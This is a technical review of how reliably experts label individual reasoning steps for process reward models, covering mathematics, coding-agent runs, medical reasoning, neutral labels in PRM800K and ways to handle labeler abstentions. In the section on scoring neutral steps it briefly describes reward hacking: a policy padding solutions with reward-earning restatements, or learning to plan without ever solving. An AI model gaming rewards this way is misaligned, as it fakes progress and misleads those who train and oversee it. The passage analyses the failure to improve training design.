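The two experts gave the same score to 58% of the solutions. Their scores were within one point on 85% and within two points on 94%. The quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalizes disagreements by the square of the distance between the two scores, was 0.76. In a second set of 50 solutions, in which a language model had planted errors, the experts' scores were always within one point but matched exactly on only 51%. For comparison, Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90.4% when graders in mathematics competitions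 only have to choose between right and wrong.

As with steps, graders agreed well on a simple verdict and much less on a finer one, though the cause may be different. Two graders can find the same flaw and deduct different amounts for it, or find different flaws and arrive at the same score. The planted errors also corresponded to particular deductions in the marking scheme, which probably made them easier to grade than the mistakes models make by themselves.

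### Are the step boundaries to blame?

Experts may agree about the mathematics and differ about which step is the first error only because the solution was split at awkward places. If a model misreads a condition at the end of step 4 and uses the misreading in step 5, an expert could reasonably mark either step. Yeadon and colleagues found that neighbouring steps were often both defensible choices.

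Missing arguments make the problem worse. If a proof covers positive and negative numbers but omits zero, the error isn't in any particular sentence. Pandit and colleagues tell their labelers to mark the last step of the proof in this situation, or, if the gap is in the derivation of an intermediate result, the step that states that result. These conventions are sensible, but the marked step depends on which convention is chosen. Without one, two labelers could give the same explanation of what is wrong and still mark different steps.

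One way to test the explanation is to count neighbouring steps as a match. This raises agreement from 43.4% to 64.3% in the physics pilot and from 52.8% to 76.9% in the textbook study. About 37% of the location disagreements in the pilot, and about 51% of those between the two mathematicians, were therefore only one step apart. Some of these would happen by chance, since two people choosing at random among ten steps pick the same one 10% of the time but land within one step of each other 28% of the time. Boundaries can therefore explain perhaps half of the disagreement over location at most.

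Making the steps more regular doesn't remove the disagreement either. Zheng and colleagues had a language model re-divide every solution so that each step was a complete piece of reasoning, and the physics researchers told their models to write one logical operation per step. Labelers still disagreed in both studies. Neither study compared these solutions with less regular versions, so the changes may have reduced the disagreement somewhat.

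Where checking is easy, people can locate errors almost perfectly. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) asked people with no special expertise to find the first mistake in model solutions to four simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of shuffled objects. At least three people judged each solution. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.979 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, but it works for any number of labelers. The word-sorting solutions averaged 11.7 steps, more than the olympiad solutions in ProcessBench, so having many steps doesn't create disagreement by itself. But Tyen and colleagues chose tasks in which mistakes were likely to be unambiguous, and the steps followed a fairly rigid format.

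Agreement was also high in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how models handle familiar puzzles. Pairs of human evaluators agreed 89% to 93% of the time when judging reasoning errors. They were told to lean towards marking an error when uncertain. Such a default can raise agreement without making anyone more certain, because people who are unsure for different reasons all record the same label.

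The solutions without errors are the clearest evidence that boundaries don't explain all the disagreement. Nobody has to choose where an error occurs in these solutions, yet unanimous agreement falls from 95.9% on grade-school problems to 80.1% on Omni-MATH. Longer solutions don't account for all of the drop. Between OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the average error-free solution shortens from 8.7 steps to 7.4, while agreement falls by another five percentage points.

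The first three annotators failed to agree on a third of the faulty GSM8K solutions in the benchmark. Lack of skill is an unlikely reason, because they were doctoral-level mathematicians checking grade-school arithmetic with reference solutions. More probably, they differed over where a misreading of the problem first became an error, though some may have checked too quickly.

A project could deal with many of these cases by letting labelers mark a short range of steps instead of a single one. This wouldn't help when two equally qualified experts disagree about whether a hard olympiad solution contains an error at all.

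## How much experts disagree about steps in code and medicine

In code and medicine, experts who disagree about a step can sometimes check the outcome. A program passes or fails its tests, and a scan may confirm a diagnosis or rule it out. But the outcome doesn't show which steps were mistakes. Experts in both fields agree fairly often that a step was wrong, especially when something has already narrowed down where to look. They agree less often on whether a step was necessary.

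### What tests leave open

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a calendar program that gives February 30 days. The agent searches the code for "February", edits a function that only formats dates, and runs the tests, which fail. It then undoes the edit and corrects the function that counts days, and the tests pass. This shows that the program works as far as the tests check, but not whether the first edit was a mistake or a reasonable way to learn how the program is organised. If the agent had stopped after that edit, the run would have failed, but the initial search would have been just as sensible.

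Copying the test result onto every step would therefore mislabel steps in both successful and failed runs. The diagnostic tool in *CodeTracer* sorts steps into correct changes, useful exploration and ineffective steps. It classed 22% of the steps in successful runs as ineffective, compared with 40% in failed runs. A policy trained on test results alone would be rewarded for that 22% and penalised for the other 60% of steps in failed runs, which the tool classed as correct or useful. The exact shares are uncertain because a model classified the steps, not people.

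Agreeing on what an agent did is much easier than agreeing on whether it should have done it. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), three annotators and a model judge independently sorted more than 15,000 actions by type, without having to decide whether any of them was a mistake. Kappa between the annotators and the model ranged from 0.76 to 0.98.

### Defects in whole runs

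In *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026), two annotators with AI coding experience independently reviewed 200 agent runs and decided whether each one contained any of 11 defects. They agreed on 83% of these judgements (kappa = 0.65), and a third reviewer settled the rest. Agreement varied greatly from one defect to another.

| Defect | What it means | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
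| Duplicate step | The agent repeats almost the same action although nothing has changed | 89% | 0.77 |
| Long chain | The run keeps growing without consolidating its progress | 88% | 0.75 |
| Dead step | The result of a step affects nothing that follows | 86% | 0.72 |
| Wrapper workflow | A stage passes work along without adding anything | 76% | 0.52 |
| Weak tool | A suitable tool exists, but the agent has trouble finding or using it | 74% | 0.47 |

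The annotators agreed most on defects they could see in the log. They could find a duplicate step mainly by comparing two commands, but to find a weak tool they had to decide what the agent should have used instead. Even duplicates required some judgement, because rerunning the same tests after an edit is good practice and doesn't count as a defect.

Agreement on visible and less visible defects may differ by more than these kappas suggest. The study's figures for its automatic detector imply that the weak-tool defect occurs in about 18% of runs. Two people judging a defect this rare would agree most of the time by chance, so 74% agreement should correspond to a kappa well below 0.47.

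These figures also describe whole runs. Two annotators count as agreeing if both report a dead step, even if they have different steps in mind, so the 0.65 isn't comparable with the mathematicians' agreement on where the first error occurs.

### Which step caused the failure?

Failure attribution is the closest equivalent of first-error labelling for agents. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, put into formal terms the definition of a decisive error that *TrajAudit* later adopted. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Correcting the mistake at step t, and adjusting the later steps to match, gives a new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake at step t is decisive if the correction turns failure into success:

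$$\Delta_t(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If several mistakes are decisive, the label goes to the earliest.

The definition is precise, but applying it means imagining a run that never happened. The result also depends on how much the later steps are allowed to change. If they can all become correct, fixing even a harmless early slip leads to success, so the "decisive" error is the first mistake, however minor. In practice, the annotators looked for the most serious mistake, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this judgement can be subjective.

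Their three annotators, all experts on AI agents, labeled 184 failures by teams of agents. The tasks were mostly general ones such as finding information on the web, not coding. Each expert marked the labels they had any doubt about, and the doubtful share ranged from 15% to 30%. They discussed the doubtful cases until everyone was persuaded, instead of taking a majority vote. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure.

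Annotators have been surprisingly consistent in locating errors in coding runs, even though these are usually longer. In *TrajAudit*, Wang and colleagues had two experienced developers independently find the earliest decisive error in 102 failed coding runs, which averaged 52 steps. Their kappa was 0.78. Two people would rarely pick the same step out of 52 by chance, so the developers must have named the same one in nearly four runs out of five. The mathematicians and physicists in the previous section agreed only about half the time.

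This does not show that code is easier to judge than mathematics. The developers knew that every run had failed, so they never had to decide whether there was an error, and they could start from the error message of the failing test. Wang and colleagues had also kept only runs that failed exactly one test, because multiple failures may have unrelated causes. This rule removed 262 of the 364 runs left after the earlier filters, including many that would probably have been harder to label.

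The study also gave the developers a rule for exploratory steps, that a wrong hypothesis becomes an error only once the agent has settled on it. This rule addresses the kind of dispute that caused the physics labelers so much trouble, but it does not specify when an agent has settled. Suppose an agent writes in step 8 that the bug is "probably in the parser", reads the parser for three steps and edits it in step 12. One labeler could mark step 8 as the error and another step 12, even though they agree on everything that happened.

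The annotators for *CodeTracer* also worked backwards from the failing test. They found the step that produced the error and traced it back through earlier decisions until they reached one with no earlier mistake behind it. They had the reference solution and could enter the agent's environment to check doubtful cases. If an installation failed because of a network fault, for example, they blamed the agent only if it could have avoided the problem. Two annotators independently labeled a random 15% of the runs and agreed with a kappa of 0.73. All the annotators co-wrote the paper, so people who know the rules less well might agree less.

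### The problem of hindsight

Working backwards makes errors easier to find, but it gives the labeler information that the agent didn't have. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, measured how long an error can stay hidden. For each of 1,184 failed coding runs, annotators recorded when the agent made the decisive error, when the run became unrecoverable, and when it first showed visible signs of trouble. Half of the runs contained their decisive error by step 7, but half were unrecoverable only by about step 12, and half had shown signs of trouble only by about step 16.

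A labeler reading such a run from the beginning might accept step 7, while one who starts from the failed test might reject it. Both labels can be right, because the step may have been appropriate when the agent took it and still have been based on something false. If the agent had no way of knowing better, a label based on hindsight penalises it for a reasonable decision. *CodeTracer* uses both standards. Its human annotators traced failures back from the end, but its instructions for model judges define an incorrect step as one that is "wrong given the evidence available at that time".

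*Failure as a Process* reports the highest agreement of any of these studies of failed coding runs, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label. However, its annotators were reviewing labels and evidence that a language model had drafted. Two people who review the same draft will tend to accept the same claims and miss the same mistakes, so some of their agreement comes from the draft.

### Why human labels are scarce for code

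Human step labels appear to be scarcer for code than for mathematics. Wang and colleagues labeled 102 runs, and they point out that an earlier benchmark of 148 runs included only 30 from software engineering. The *CodeTracer* and Zhao datasets contain a few thousand runs between them, while PRM800K has about 800,000 verdicts on individual steps of mathematics. The code datasets above also serve mainly to diagnose failures by recording where a run went wrong, which doesn't require a verdict on every step.

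Step labels from different studies are also hard to combine. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) complain in *Annotrace* that every study of agent failures builds its own labelling tool and then throws it away. They add that existing tools leave people unsure what the smallest unit to label is. One project may count each command as a step while another counts a whole message, and a label on a message doesn't show which command in it was wrong.

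Developers can label steps in code without human judgement by using rollout estimates, with tests in place of the answer key. This is expensive for agents. Wang and colleagues put the cost of a single run at nearly a dollar. Eight rollouts from each step of a 52-step run would mean 416 attempts, or roughly $200 if the average attempt covers half the task. A binary search for only the first error would need about 48 attempts. As in mathematics, the labels would measure only how promising a step was, not whether it was right.

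### Physicians and planted errors

In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) created a large set of medical step labels that physicians have reviewed. They started with sound medical reasoning and had language models insert 14 types of error, such as replacing medical facts, deleting safety checks or inventing test results. In one case, the altered reasoning includes an invented result for AFP, a blood marker for certain tumours. Later steps rely on this result, yet the reasoning still ends with the correct diagnosis.

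A group of 86 physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed 14,982 of these altered cases. In nearly every review, one physician corrected the reasoning and the proposed labels, and another checked the result. To measure agreement, Zheng and colleagues had two physicians independently review each of 1,000 cases. Across 5,763 steps, the pairs agreed on whether the step was wrong 84.7% of the time (kappa = 0.69).

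Both physicians saw the same proposed labels, so they probably agreed more often than they would have if they had to find the errors in unlabeled text. Accepting a proposed label made it the physician's answer, so two physicians who approved everything without reading it would have agreed perfectly. They clearly did more than that, since they disagreed on about 15% of steps. A step could only be right or wrong, so in each disagreement exactly one physician rejected the proposed label.

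All 1,000 cases also came from reasoning written by medical experts. A PRM mostly has to judge reasoning written by models, but nobody measured how well the physicians agreed on the model-written part of the dataset.

### Letting models overrule physicians

Zheng and colleagues then kept a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, which is hard to justify. They removed the 1,600 cases that did not meet this condition, about 11% of the total.

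Physicians reviewing thousands of cases will sometimes misread a sentence or mark the wrong step, and a vote by models can easily catch these mistakes. But the models would also reject a physician's correction if it depended on knowledge they lacked. Those cases are the most valuable ones in a dataset meant to test and train models. Leaving them out makes models look better at medicine than they are, and a PRM trained on the remaining cases never learns from them.

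The check was also one-sided, since it applied only to the proposed labels that physicians changed. One physician could accept an automated label, but a physician's correction needed the support of two models. A third physician could have settled the disputed cases instead, but the procedure didn't include one.

The physicians' work still improved the data. A PRM trained on the reviewed labels caught 6.6 percentage points more of the wrong steps than one trained on unreviewed labels, and it raised false alarms on 2.1% of correct solutions instead of 5.6%. However, the test labels had been through the same model vote, so the comparison covers only cases in which the vote hadn't blocked a physician's correction. Zheng and colleagues have released the original annotations, the model votes and the reasons for filtering, so other researchers can apply a different rule.

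### Would natural errors be harder to agree on?

The answer is probably yes, because planted errors are unusually clear. Each one belongs to a named type, and a program verified its location by comparing the text before and after the change. The errors are also frequent and severe. On average, 3.3 of the 9.6 steps in an altered solution are wrong, and 97% of the altered test solutions rate as major or critical under the study's own rules.

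A PRM trained on these data caught 97.5% of the steps with a wrong number, but only 68.8% of those with a missing safety check and 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite, such as failing to check kidney function before a scan that uses contrast dye. Errors of omission are less visible because a reader has to know that a check should be there to notice that it's missing. Physicians may well disagree about these errors too, but the 84.7% covers all types of error together, so it doesn't show whether they do.

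The dataset of paediatric urology cases described earlier, which Kohli and colleagues call UroReason, contains natural errors. A senior and a junior physician labeled 305 segments of a small language model's reasoning about what to do next in these cases.

| Label | Segments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 160 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 74 | 24% |
| Uncertain | 71 | 23% |

The label "uncertain" here describes the statement, not the physician. It covers statements that are vague, hedged, incomplete or only partly true, and a physician can be quite sure that a statement is partly true. In one case, the model wrote that a patient's improving pain suggested "a benign vascular or mechanical cause". The physician objected that it wasn't clear what the "benign" cause was, but didn't call the statement false. The label also covers overconfident statements, even though overconfidence and hedging need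 opposite corrections.

Nearly half of the flawed segments, then, were not plainly wrong. A dataset of planted errors contains few steps like these, because it is hard to write a misleading but defensible sentence on purpose. Kohli and colleagues don't report how often their two physicians gave the same label, so UroReason can't directly show how much harder it is to agree on such steps.

They count all 71 uncertain segments as untrustworthy, because a partly true statement can mislead a doctor by leaving out an important qualification. This doubles the share of problematic segments from 24% to 48%, so the three original labels are a better choice for training a PRM.

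### Why model judges missed the problems

The same choice affects how badly language models appear to do as judges. Kohli and colleagues asked eight models to label the segments. The share of problematic segments that a model flagged (its specificity) ranged from 4% to 43%, though the paper's introduction gives the upper end as 41%. The models accepted between 82% and 99% of the good segments, so their main fault was approving too much.

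Part of this weakness comes from the instructions. The models had to flag steps that were clinically inappropriate, unsupported, inconsistent or contradicted by the case. The instructions did not include hedged or partly true statements, which also counted as wrong. A judge that flagged all 74 incorrect segments but accepted all 71 uncertain ones would have a specificity of only 0.51, and the best judge's 0.43 looks respectable against that ceiling.

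The weakest judge flagged only six of the 145 problematic segments. The instructions can't fully explain this, because the judge missed at least 68 segments that were plainly incorrect.

Models do better on planted errors than on natural ones. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.4 caught 79.0% of the wrong steps and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 82.5%. On the urology cases, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 43% and 41% of the problematic segments. These results aren't directly comparable, because the models and the definitions of an error both differ, and newer models may do better on both. Still, they suggest that a high score on planted errors doesn't reliably predict how well a model will catch natural ones.

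### Was the scan necessary?

Physicians agree least when judging how important a step was. *DDx-TRACE* (2026) is a benchmark of 211 difficult cases from neuroradiology, which uses imaging to diagnose diseases of the brain and nervous system. A model starts with the patient's history, requests scans one at a time, and stops when it is ready to give a diagnosis. To evaluate the model's choices, at least two physicians independently labeled the scans in each case as essential, optional or unnecessary.

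The physicians agreed on 75.2% of these labels, which sounds reasonable, but kappa was only 0.360. Rearranging the formula for kappa shows why:

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.752 - 0.360}{1 - 0.360} \approx 0.61$$

The physicians agreed 75.2% of the time, but they would have agreed 61% of the time if they had labeled scans at random while using each label as often as they did. Chance agreement can be this high only if one label is much more common than the others. Most of the 75.2% therefore reflects how often the physicians used the common label, not how well they agreed on particular scans.

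The cases came from published teaching material, so the correct diagnosis was already known. Knowing the diagnosis didn't resolve the disagreements, which were mostly about whether a scan was essential or optional. A scan can help confirm a diagnosis that a careful physician would have reached without it. Two physicians can agree on everything the scan shows and still differ on how sure they want to be before they stop testing.

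These borderline labels have a large effect on the scores. The benchmark measures the share of essential scans that a model requests. Suppose a case has three essential scans and the model requests two of them. It scores 67%. If the physicians had labeled the missed scan optional, the model would have scored 100% for the same requests.

Senior physicians settled most of the disagreements but found 20 cases too contradictory to resolve. The researchers tested models on only the other 191. Unlike ProcessBench, their public dataset still includes the disputed cases. Medical educators have a method for questions like these, the script concordance test, which gives partial credit for an answer that only some experts chose.

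### What later evidence can and cannot settle

Code and medicine differ most in what people can do after they disagree about a step. Enough evidence would settle some of these disagreements but not others.

| Disputed step | Evidence that could help | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Code: an edit that may have caused a failure | Correct the edit and run the agent again from that point | Whether the agent could have known better |
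| Code: a search that found nothing | See whether the agent used the result to rule something out | Whether the search was worth trying |
| Medicine: "appendicitis is the most likely cause" | A scan or an operation | Whether the suspicion was reasonable beforehand |
| Medicine: "no further imaging is needed" | The patient's later health | Whether a scan would have changed the outcome |
| Medicine: a scan that one physician calls essential | Records showing how often the scan changes the diagnosis | How much benefit makes a scan essential |

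The great advantage of code is that an agent's run can be restarted from the disputed step. Wang and colleagues did this with 30 of their labels, and every corrected run succeeded. But they had no comparison group, and because agents are unpredictable, some runs might have succeeded on a second attempt without the correction. The replacement step could also contain a corrected plan, which gives the agent a hint as well as removing its mistake. A better test would run the agent ten times with the original step and ten times with a minimal correction. One success with the original and nine with the correction would be strong evidence that the step was a mistake.

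A physician can't go back and try a different decision on the same patient. If the patient recovers without a scan, this doesn't show that skipping it was wise, and if the patient gets worse, an earlier scan might have made no difference. Records of similar patients can show how often a scan helps, but not whether it would have helped this one. But medicine sometimes has better evidence about the final answer than software does. A tissue sample can show directly which disease a patient has, while software tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

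In both code and medicine, the outcome can't show whether a decision was reasonable at the time, because good and careless decisions can each turn out well or badly. A labeler who already knows the outcome may also find it hard to judge the step as it looked then.

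## Abstentions and neutral labels

Some projects let labelers skip a step, flag it, or give it a middle label such as "neutral" instead of calling it correct or incorrect. The training code then has to turn that response into a target for the PRM or leave the step out, and the right choice depends on why the labeler chose that response.

### Three ways of not choosing

Suppose people are labelling solutions to the opening equation, 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5. They might hold back for any of these reasons:

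| Response | Example | What it describes | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot judge this" | The step uses a matrix method that the labeler never learned | The labeler | Someone who knows the method |
| "This is neither good nor bad" | "11 is a prime number" | The step | Nothing, because the labeler has no doubt |
| "This could be read either way" | "Take x = 10", which may be a trial or a claim | The wording, or the labelling rules | The next few steps, or a clearer rule |

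If the dataset records all three as a blank or a 0, nobody can separate them later. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) notes that labelers abstain for many reasons, but the model being trained receives no label whatever the reason.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes abstaining from giving an uncertain verdict. Its 13 judges, who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, graded 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. They could abstain if they lacked expertise or if a proof was too complex or convoluted. They could also mark a verdict as uncertain, which proved useful for nearly correct proofs with subtle errors.

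The judges marked fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain, but when two judges graded the same proof, as happened for about a tenth of the proofs, their verdicts differed 9.6% of the time. If uncertain verdicts were as rare among these proofs as among the rest, they could account for at most a third of the disagreements. Dekoninck and colleagues traced most of the disagreements to errors that one judge had overlooked. A judge who overlooks an error has no reason to feel unsure, so abstentions and uncertainty flags don't record these cases.

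### What "neutral" means in PRM800K

The paper that introduced PRM800K defines the dataset's neutral label in two ways. In the main text, Lightman and colleagues write that neutral "indicates ambiguity", such as when a step is subtly misleading, or is technically valid but a poor suggestion. They allowed the label so that they could decide later how to treat ambiguous steps.

The paper's appendix, which summarizes the labelers' instructions, describes something else. There a step is neutral if it is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. It is positive if it also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative. The two definitions give different labels to the same steps:

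| Step | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and easy to check, but only restates the problem | positive | neutral |
| Literally true but subtly misleading | neutral | negative |
| Correct and helpful, but slow to check | positive | negative |

The released data follow the appendix. OpenAI's notes on the dataset include a labeled solution to a problem about the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first step only states the goal and is rated 0, with the explanation that it isn't incorrect but makes no progress. The second step proposes factoring both numbers into primes and is also rated 0, although this method solves the problem. Whether a plan counts as progress is a matter of opinion, and the instructions described the line between the two labels as fuzzy and told labelers to pick whichever they could justify.

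A neutral label in PRM800K usually means that the labeler judged the step correct. Converting it to a soft label of 0.5 would be a mistake because it would train the PRM to give a sound restatement of the problem an even chance of being wrong.

### Where the real doubt went

Labelers who were stuck had two other options. They could flag a step that they didn't know how to label, which OpenAI says they rarely did. The instructions had asked them to do this sparingly, for steps that the rules didn't cover. They could also abandon the whole solution, which the dataset records as "give_up" whether the problem was taking too long or the instructions were unclear. Only broken problems have their own code, "bad_problem".

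Most users of the dataset never see the solutions that labelers abandoned. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions and trained on about 800,000 labels from 75,000 solutions, after removing labels used for quality control and labels from tasks that the labeler couldn't complete. The removed quarter includes both groups, so it isn't the share that labelers abandoned. The full release records how the labeling of each solution ended, so researchers can count the abandoned solutions and check whether they come mainly from hard problems.

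An early phase of the project also showed what can happen when neutral steps carry no penalty. In phase 1, which produced about 5% of the labels, the model proposed several versions of each step and labelers rated them all. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in what the paper calls "endless sequences of neutral steps", where each step was reasonable but the solution made little progress. In phase 2, the researchers generated whole solutions in advance and stopped the labeling at the first negative step.

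### Four scoring rules, nearly the same result

The PRM trained on these labels gives each step a probability of being positive, neutral or negative. When using it to choose among solutions, the researchers tried counting the neutral probability both for and against a step. The best-of-1,860 results in the first section come from counting it for the step, and the table compares them with the results of counting it against the step.

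| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst results differ by four problems out of 500. Counting neutral labels as positive slightly improves results with the product and slightly worsens them with the minimum, so the table gives no real reason to prefer either way of counting them.

The treatment of neutral steps can matter even when it has little effect on best-of-N selection, where all the candidates come from one fixed model and often begin in similar ways. Suppose two solutions both open by restating the problem, and the PRM gives that step probabilities of 0.10 for positive, 0.85 for neutral and 0.05 for negative. The step scores 0.95 if neutral counts as positive and 0.10 if it counts as negative. Switching from the first treatment to the second at this step divides each solution's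 product of step scores by 9.5, so their order stays the same.

The test also left out the solutions in which neutral steps do the most harm, those that stall indefinitely. According to OpenAI, the researchers discarded any solution that hadn't reached an answer within 1,024 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model writes).

Reinforcement learning removes both protections, because the policy can change how many neutral steps it writes. If each one scores 0.95 and the method adds up the rewards, ten restatements of the problem earn 9.5 without solving anything. Cheng and colleagues observed a similar failure, in which the policy learned to plan and never solved the problem. If neutral steps count as negative, the policy may learn to leave out plans and explanations that a reader needs. Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, so their four nearly equal results don't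 show how large either effect would be.

### What training can do with an abstention

The simplest approach is to mask the step, so that it has no effect on the loss. This adds a factor m_i to the formula from the first section, equal to 1 if step i has a verdict and 0 if the labeler skipped it:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} m_i \left[\, y_i \log r_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - r_i) \,\right]$$

In the training code Lambert prints, a label of −100 marks every position the loss should ignore, while neutral is a class the PRM learns to predict. A skipped step can receive −100. The PRM will still score similar steps later, using what it learned from the steps people labeled.

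Masking is more complicated when labelers look for the first error. Suppose a labeler accepts steps 1 to 3, skips step 4, accepts step 5 and rejects step 6. Step 6 is the first error only if step 4 is correct. The project can mask only step 4 if each label describes a single step. But if accepting a step means that everything so far is correct, the label on step 5 is unsupported, and the project should mask it too.

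A project can also make abstention a third class. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) describes this for a program that classifies tumours as malignant or benign, with some training examples labeled "abstention". The type of loss stays the same, but choosing those examples is hard. Blurred images are obvious candidates, but experts often can't predict which clear images will be difficult for the program. Similarly, a PRM trained on skipped steps learns which steps people skip. This could help send those steps to a specialist, but a step that a labeler can't judge because the method is unfamiliar may be easy for the PRM.

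The probability of the third class also has to be combined with the other two into a single score. If the PRM gives a step probabilities of 0.50 for correct, 0.10 for incorrect and 0.40 for skipped, the step scores 0.50 if skipped counts as incorrect and 0.90 if it counts as correct. Leaving out the skipped class and dividing 0.50 by the remaining 0.60 gives 0.83, which assumes that skipped steps are correct as often as labeled ones.

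Asking more people keeps the step in the dataset but costs more. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* for MedQADE, a set of 19,000 short answers that models wrote to 3,800 medical questions. Physicians judged whole answers rather than steps. They could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, but they had to mark it incorrect if it was too vague for anyone to tell whether it was right.

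Two physicians judged the answers to most of the questions. The consensus was the majority verdict among the physicians who didn't abstain. If an answer had no majority, a tenth physician judged all the answers to that question, which settled 2,537 of the 2,770 open cases. In the end, 2.0% of the 19,000 answers had no consensus. ProcessBench discarded about 30% of its solutions, but its labelers had to agree on where an error was.

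Some "consensus" labels in MedQADE were based on only one physician's verdict. The tenth physician's verdicts created 120 new ties on answers that had previously been settled. A third verdict can't produce a tie when the first two agree, so each of these answers must have had a single verdict, presumably because the other physician had abstained, and the tenth physician disagreed with it. More such labels probably remain, because the tenth physician saw only questions with at least one unsettled answer. A project that removes abstentions before taking a majority should also record how many people voted.

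The remaining option is to count doubt as a verdict, usually a negative one. Dekoninck and colleagues told judges to reject a proof that calls a step trivial when the reason isn't obvious, on the assumption that the model doesn't know how to derive it. Similarly, when Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label steps for smaller ones, they counted a step as incorrect if the large PRM gave the negative label a probability above 20%. Such a rule makes sense if the writer has to convince the reader, but if its labels are taken to show which steps are false, they will be wrong about many sound ones.

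### How much doubt justifies abstaining?

Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), answers this question by comparing costs. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, an abstention costs c and a right verdict costs nothing. If the labeler gives the step a probability p of being correct, accepting it has an expected cost of 1 − p and rejecting it has an expected cost of p. The labeler should choose the cheapest option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the result for two classes in this form:

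$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{correct} & \text{if } p > 1 - c \\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } c \le p \le 1 - c \\ \text{incorrect} & \text{if } p < c \end{cases}$$

If a wrong label has a penalty of 1 and abstaining has a penalty of c = 0.2, a labeler should accept a step whose probability p of being correct is 0.85, abstain at 0.75 and reject at 0.10. The labeler only has to know which range p is in, since a step is accepted whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. If c is above 0.5, the labeler should never abstain, because even a random guess has a lower expected penalty.

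The penalties for the two kinds of error don't have to be equal. If a project considers accepting a wrong step twice as harmful as rejecting a right one, the penalty for accepting becomes 2(1 − p). With c still at 0.2, the labeler should accept a step only when p is above 0.9. The value of c should reflect what happens to skipped steps. If a specialist will spend ten minutes on each one, as in Hard2Verify, c includes that time. If the project masks them, c is the value of the lost label.

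Chow's rule assumes that p is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is not the best one when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. People's estimates do contain errors. A labeler who feels 90% sure but is right only 70% of the time will give a verdict when c is 0.2, but should abstain because the expected loss from a verdict is 0.3. A project can detect this overconfidence by including steps with known labels and comparing how sure people were with how often they were right.

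### When skipping hides the errors

Even sensible abstentions can distort the remaining data. Suppose 80 of 200 hard steps are wrong, and labelers skip 120 of the 200 and label the rest correctly. What the PRM learns depends on which steps they skip.

| Skipped steps | Wrong steps labeled | Right steps labeled | Error rate among labeled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 wrong, 72 right | 32 | 48 | 40% |
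| 60 wrong, 60 right | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| 20 wrong, 100 right | 60 | 20 | 75% |

In the top row, skipping is unrelated to correctness. The labelers skip 60% of the wrong steps and 60% of the right ones, so the error rate among the steps they label stays at its true value of 40%. In the middle row, they skip three-quarters of the wrong steps but only half of the right ones, and the error rate falls to 25%. This could happen if the remaining errors are subtle and the labelers suspect a mistake but can't find it. The bottom row could arise if one clear mistake is enough to reject a step, while accepting it requires checking every part.

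More data of the same kind won't correct this. Given 200,000 steps, labelers with the same habits would mark 20,000 of 80,000 steps as wrong, which is still 25%, and the larger sample would make that inaccurate figure look more certain.

A PRM trained with the skipped steps masked would learn to give a typical step of this kind a score of about 0.75, although the true chance that it is correct is 0.60. The error grows when scores are multiplied. If the steps are right or wrong independently, a solution with five of them would score 0.24 instead of 0.08. Counting all the skipped steps as correct or all as incorrect doesn't help. In the middle row, the error rate would be 10% if they all counted as correct and 70% if they all counted as incorrect.

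Checking a sample of the skipped steps does help. A specialist could judge a random 30 of the 120. If 15 are wrong, the project can estimate that 60 of the skipped steps are wrong, which brings the total number of wrong steps back to 80. It could then count each labeled wrong step four times and each labeled right step twice, which restores the 40% share of wrong steps. This corrects the average score but may not improve the PRM on subtle errors, since the wrong steps that labelers marked were probably the obvious ones, so the specialist's own labels are valuable too.

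Masking is safe if, among items that look the same to the model, the chance that a labeler answers does not depend on the true label. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026) state this condition formally in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*. For a PRM, labelers can skip long calculations more often than short ones, as long as they skip sound and faulty calculations of the same kind equally often. The labeled data alone can't show whether this holds, because checking it requires the missing labels.

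People abstain more often on harder items. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan analysed data in which ten people sorted 2,999 consumer complaints by product. They answered 97.2% of the time on the tenth of complaints that were easiest for a model to classify, and 82.7% of the time on the hardest tenth. In MedQADE, the median physician abstained on 2.68% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.74% of the answers to the hardest. The physicians rated the difficulty themselves, so this increase is partly due to people calling a question hard when they can't judge the answers.

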